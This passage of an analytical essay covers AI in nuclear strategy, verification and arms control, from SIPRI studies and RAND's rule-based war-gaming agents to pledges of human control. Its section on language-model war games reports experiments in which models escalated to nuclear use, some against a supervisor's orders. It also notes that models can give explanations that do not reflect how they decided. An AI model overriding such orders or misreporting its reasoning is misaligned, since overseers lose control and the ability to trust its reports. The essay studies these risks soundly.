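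Rivals might also misjudge each other's AI, because satellite photographs can show missile silos but not the quality of a program. Jean-Marc Rickli argued that a state might therefore take dangerous steps merely because it believed, even wrongly, that an enemy's AI could find and destroy its missiles.

The debate over submarines is a good example. Many states keep part of their nuclear force at sea because submarines are hard to find. Some analysts thought that large numbers of cheap underwater drones would end this advantage. Boulanin found the opposing case stronger in the near term, since the drones' sensors had a short range and missile submarines patrol huge areas. But a government that expects its submarines to serve for 30 years may worry about the drones anyway, and start building more weapons long before anyone knows who is right.

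Michael Horowitz saw a greater danger in conventional war. If AI made conventional combat much faster, a nuclear state might fear losing its missiles before it could respond, and might adopt launch on warning or even strike first. AI could have this effect without being used in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. A promise to keep AI out of the launch decision would therefore address only part of the risk.

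Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, were more cautious about the overall effect. They expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly, and thought it could weaken or strengthen stability. A weaker power's deterrent would suffer if a dominant rival improved its forces, but improving its own forces might make the weaker power more secure and the relationship more stable. They found it hard to imagine AI causing nuclear use unless political tension and poor communication played at least as large a part.

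Since several contributors regarded the risks as old ones made worse, many of the 2019 recommendations were also old: promises not to use nuclear weapons first, lower alert levels and more exchange of information. Newer proposals included a binding agreement on human control over launch and a promise not to use AI to interfere with another state's command systems. The 2020 report recommended raising awareness, building confidence through transparency, cooperating on the technical problems and agreeing on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

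Transparency is the hardest of these to achieve. A state that reveals how its AI works may help an enemy deceive it, and a state with weak AI has a reason to exaggerate its capabilities. The Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret, even though a doomsday system can deter only enemies who know about it.

### Two first attempts

SIPRI advertised Din's book as the first broad overview of information technology, especially machine intelligence, in international security. In his preface to Boulanin's 2019 volume, SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, likewise described the new project as "a first attempt to present a nuanced analysis" of how using AI could affect the global strategic landscape and international security.

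The claims are compatible if the later one refers only to recent machine learning. The context suggests that it does, because Smith was writing about current technological change. Nobody could have analysed the effects of deep learning in 1987. If the later claim covers AI in general, Din's book is an obvious predecessor from the same institute. The word "first" is generous even on the narrower reading, because Boulanin's introduction lists several notable studies of AI and nuclear strategy from 2017 and 2018, including one by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

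Din's book and Boulanin's volume both begin with a primer on AI, go on to weapons and strategy, and include authors from Russia or the Soviet Union. Din's gives much more space to how computers could help arms control, which Boulanin's covers mainly in one chapter. Opacity, a main technical concern in 2019, had hardly been a problem with expert systems.

Borrie's chapter on the lessons of the Cold War does not cite Din, although it is the natural place to do so. Borrie did cite other work from the period, including a 1987 Brookings Institution book on managing nuclear operations, a 1988 essay by Paul Bracken and a 1989 American master's thesis on command and control. This makes the omission more significant than it would be in a chapter with only recent sources. It suggests that, even at SIPRI, a writer could cover the history of nuclear automation without Din's volume. Vladislav Chernavskikh's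 paper on AI and nuclear weapons, published by SIPRI (2024), used Borrie as its source for Cold War automation.

### Where the 2019 judgement has aged

The experts of 2019 were thinking of programs that recognise images, sort signals or steer vehicles. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency objected that there is too little data on many military problems to train such programs. That objection is weaker now because, according to SIPRI's 2024 paper, developers can train a general-purpose model on a vast range of material and then adapt it to a specialised task with far less data. Nuclear crises remain a difficult case because there have been so few of them and governments keep much of the record secret.

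Borrie also wrote that machines struggled with contextual thinking, and he treated Petrov's scepticism as something that people supplied. A current language model can easily generate the question of why an enemy would attack with only five missiles, but its training data may include accounts of Petrov. A false alarm unlike any on record would be a fairer test, and no government could safely assume that a model would pass it.

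By 2024 the United States, China, Britain and France were all exploring language models for military work such as analysis, simulation or cyber defence. Chernavskikh found no fully operational advanced capability among these projects, and listed reasons for caution: models produce false statements that sound confident, attackers can corrupt their training data, and old military systems are hard to connect to them. The models have improved greatly since then, but the danger of tampering remains, and users may become less careful as models improve.

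Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026) focuses on this problem of trust. They distinguish automated defences, which might start a war on their own, from systems that advise leaders on whether to start one. Leaders may follow such advice because it sounds like reasoned judgement, which Erskine and Miller say these systems only imitate. That seems too dismissive of what the systems can now do, but the practical warning does not depend on it.

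The executive summary of Boulanin's volume also advised policymakers not to worry about superintelligent systems that learn to resist human control. Putting the failings of existing systems first was reasonable in 2019, but the advice now looks too confident. In October 2026 the United Nations began an initiative on military AI in response to "dire concerns" about a threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

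### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use, but their promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision to use the weapons. This was the two countries' first such joint statement, and it was not legally binding.

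The difference in wording matters because AI is most useful before the decision, in finding and interpreting signs of an attack. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quoted the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. Kimball campaigns for arms control and was choosing evidence for a warning, but the quotation shows that the narrower promise rules out little. A president's approval could still be as nominal as that of an officer who relies on targeting software.

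States without nuclear weapons have pressed for more. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though the United States and Russia voted against it. A year later, speakers at a forum in New York warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, Karim reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

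If the nuclear powers accepted a common rule, compliance would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and submarines, but to establish that a person had really controlled a launch decision, they would need to know what the warning software showed, what it left out and whether anyone had time to question it. This is among the information that nuclear states are least willing to reveal.

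## AI as a tool for verification and arms control planning

Din warned of control failures and accidental war, but he also argued that AI could improve arms control, and the book's last four chapters address that possibility. The campaign against autonomous weapons has said little about it, since the campaign exists to restrict a technology rather than find uses for it.

### Reading satellite images

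SIPRI's description of the book does not summarise Torleiv Orhaug's chapter on monitoring and verification, but his other work shows his interests. For an earlier SIPRI volume on the military uses of space, to which Din also contributed, he and G. Forssell wrote about extracting information from images. In SIPRI's *Satellites for Arms Control and Crisis Monitoring* (1987), Orhaug discussed the technology a European monitoring agency would need.

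A digital satellite image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of a small patch of ground. A computer can sharpen the image, align it with last month's image of the same place and subtract one from the other. The result shows which patches have changed, so an analyst can go straight to a new road or a freshly dug pit. France's civilian SPOT satellite, launched in 1986, recorded patches ten metres across, so a mobile missile launcher covered about two of them. SIPRI's satellite book judged that civilian data were approaching what many verification tasks required, and that the serious obstacles to an international monitoring agency were institutional and political.

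The superpowers' own satellites saw much more, and their targets were easy to spot. Chayes (2021) points out that Cold War nuclear systems were large and fixed, and that the two sides even opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite passed over to show that the declared missiles were still inside.

A machine-learning program trained on images of launchers can search new images for similar objects. The same approach can help separate small underground explosions from earthquakes in seismic recordings. It works less well for rare targets, such as secret weapons plants. A government that knows what the program is trained to detect can also hide those objects or build decoys.

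Some treaty violations do not show in photographs. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so better image recognition would not have helped inspectors tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors distinguished them with equipment that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

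Boulanin and colleagues devoted a box in their 2020 SIPRI report to machine learning in nuclear verification and recommended exploring how AI could benefit arms control.

### How much inspection is enough

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour used game theory to study verification. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether a state keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

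Suppose, using invented figures, that a state gains 2 from an undetected violation, loses 6 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the overall chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p* on average. The state therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if *p* is at least 1 in 4.

Suppose that the treaty covers 100 sites, that a cheat would use only one of them, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit each year. If a visit to the right site exposes the violation half the time, inspectors need 50 visits a year for a 1 in 4 chance of detecting it. If better sensors raise the success rate to 90 per cent, 28 visits are enough. At 25 per cent, they would have to visit every site, and below that, even visiting every site once would not deter cheating.

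Software could also reduce the number of visits by narrowing the search. If it cut the list to 20 suspicious sites, ten visits would be enough, even if inspections worked only half the time. But a state that knew which 80 sites the software had cleared would cheat at one of those.

Deterring cheating depends as much on the penalty as on the sensors. If the state lost only 1 by being caught, the chance of detection would have to reach 2 in 3, which inspectors with a 50 per cent success rate could not achieve however many sites they visited. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after years of deadlock over alleged Russian violations. It was already convinced that Russia was cheating, so better detection would probably have changed little.

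In *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (1992), Kilgour and Brams compared two versions of such a game. When both sides choose at the same time, there are three possible equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. The inspected state does not comply with certainty in any of them. One reason is that inspections cost money, so an inspector who was sure of compliance would stop inspecting, and the state would then gain by cheating.

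In the second version, the inspector moves first, announcing an inspection strategy and credibly committing to it. This deters cheating with certainty if the chance of detection is above a threshold, and it generally leaves both sides better off. In the illustration, where inspections detect cheating half the time, a binding promise of 51 visits would leave a cheater worse off on average.

A promise to keep inspecting is difficult to keep, because after years without a violation a government will be tempted to save money on inspections. The INF Treaty allowed each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, starting at 20, but did not require either side to use it. Kilgour and Brams published their result five years after Din's book, so their 1987 chapter may not have included it.

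### Rules in place of players

The inspection game assumes that a government calculates its gains and losses. Paul K. Davis wanted to represent leaders who act instead on habit, fear or a wrong idea of their opponent. He directed the RAND Corporation's Strategy Assessment Center, which was trying to automate war games for the Pentagon. Games with human teams were slow and expensive, and a single game could not show what would have happened with someone else playing the president.

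*Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) explains how programs called agents replaced the human teams. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States. A Scenario Agent decided what third countries would do, and a Force Agent worked out the results of battles. Analysts could still have people take over a team.

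The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, described each situation by 15 measures, such as where the conflict was and how far it had escalated. It compared the situation with a small set of examples and took the action attached to the closest one. Davis called it "essentially a black box". Later agents used if-then rules written in near-English, which analysts could read and change. One rule made a Soviet leadership treat NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe.

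At each turn, the rule-based Red Agent checked whether its war plan was still working. If not, it decided how far it would escalate, set its objectives and picked a new plan. It usually tested the new plan in a game within the game, using its own assumptions about how Blue and other countries would respond. If the plan failed, the agent tried another. Because these assumptions could be wrong, the agent could misjudge an opponent, as a real government might.

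Because nobody could be sure how Soviet or American leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) proposed modeling several versions of each, called "Ivans" and "Sams". For each version, an analyst wrote a short essay about the leadership's outlook and temperament, filled in a checklist of traits such as its willingness to use nuclear weapons, and then wrote the rules for its behavior. Analysts could then run the same crisis with a cautious Ivan and a reckless one. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) presents the ability to vary an enemy's strategy as the main attraction of such models, since most combat simulations embedded that strategy in their scripts.

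Davis was frank about the difficulties. Expert systems need experts, but no one had fought a nuclear war, or even a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The system needed thousands of rules, and although it ran by 1984, it had far too few war plans. Computer scientists, retired officers, economists and historians disagreed about what a good model looked like, and some system designers strongly objected to diagrams with arrows pointing upwards. Some of the English-like programming was "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole", which qualifies the idea that people could check the reasoning of 1980s AI.

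No one could validate the models against real events either. In 1986, Davis and colleagues proposed more modest tests: whether a model usually did as well as the human control teams in war games, whether it included the factors that experienced people thought important, and whether it helped analysts see where they disagreed. These are reasonable tests of a tool for discussion, but a model could pass all of them and still be wrong about what the Soviet Union would do.

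*Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) is the part of this work that bears most directly on arms control. Most of the routes to a nuclear first strike that Davis identified involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable and the enemy was about to start it. He recommended forces that could survive an attack, less emphasis on prompt retaliation, and better preparation of leaders for crises, through both unilateral and negotiated steps. Some of these aims can conflict with verification. Mobile missiles, for example, are safer and less tempting to attack than missiles in silos, but they are harder to find and count. Davis thought weapons could be both survivable and verifiable.

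### ARMCO-1

SIPRI's description does not explain what questions Din's own expert system answered or whose knowledge it contained, so any account of how it worked is a guess based on the type of program.

Treaties contain some rules that suit an expert system. The 1979 SALT II agreement, for instance, counted a launcher as a multiple-warhead launcher if its type had been built and tested for such missiles, regardless of what it held. A programmer could write that as an if-then rule and use it to check a proposed force against the treaty's limits. Judging whether a proposal is fair or would make war less likely is much harder, because American and Soviet specialists would have written different rules. A program could at least have shown them which rules they disagreed on.

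### War games played by language models

Language models remove most of the work of writing rules. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, built a game with two friendly players and one enemy, in which a person or a language model can take any of the three roles. RAND's system had offered much the same choice. Bennett and Davis (1984) wrote in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that any or all of its players could be automated. APL says its tools could cut the time needed to plan and run a war game from months to as little as a few days.

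Fujimoto and Benz summarise two experiments on how such players behave. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for simulated countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but in rare cases most models escalated to violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer.

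Those models are now old, so the results cannot show how often current ones would escalate. Human players also escalate in war games, so a fair test would give people and models the same crisis. An analyst could trace a bad decision by a rule-based Red Agent to particular rules, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Running the game many times shows how much the model's choices vary, but it does not show whether a real government would make the same choices.

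In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) suggest a more defensible use, helping players understand how an adversary with uncertain or mistaken information might see a conflict. A model can help with this even if its predictions are wrong.

### Verifying limits on AI

Inspectors would find AI itself much harder to check than missiles. Two drones can look identical even if one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks on its own, and a software update could remove the need for approval after the inspectors leave. Copying the software costs almost nothing and needs no factory that a satellite could photograph. A government would also hesitate to show inspectors its code.

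Even full access might not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements used in nuclear verification, which experts can check independently. Researchers' methods for working out what happens inside a trained model do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. In terms of the inspection example, the chance that a visit exposes a violation may be below 25 per cent, in which case more visits do not solve the problem.

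The best current approach is to monitor the hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. An analysis in War on the Rocks outlines a secretariat, run jointly by the parties to an agreement, that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request access under agreed conditions. The parties would decide in advance what counted as a significant breach and what would follow, which would help make the penalty for cheating believable.

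This could work for very large models, but it would miss a drone's guidance program, which is small enough to run on a cheap chip. For autonomous weapons, inspectors could check records of attacks instead. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each attack and deposit a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors could use such a record to show that an operator approved a strike, and how quickly, but not that the operator understood it. A state could also leave an attack out of its records.

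Nonproliferation eLearning's *Arms Control and EDT* doubts that new technology can compensate for a lack of trust. This seems too pessimistic, because Washington and Moscow hardly trusted each other when they signed the INF Treaty, though both wanted to eliminate the missiles. The War on the Rocks analysis is more accurate in saying that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint. The Geneva talks showed that the leading military powers largely lack that interest when it comes to autonomous weapons.
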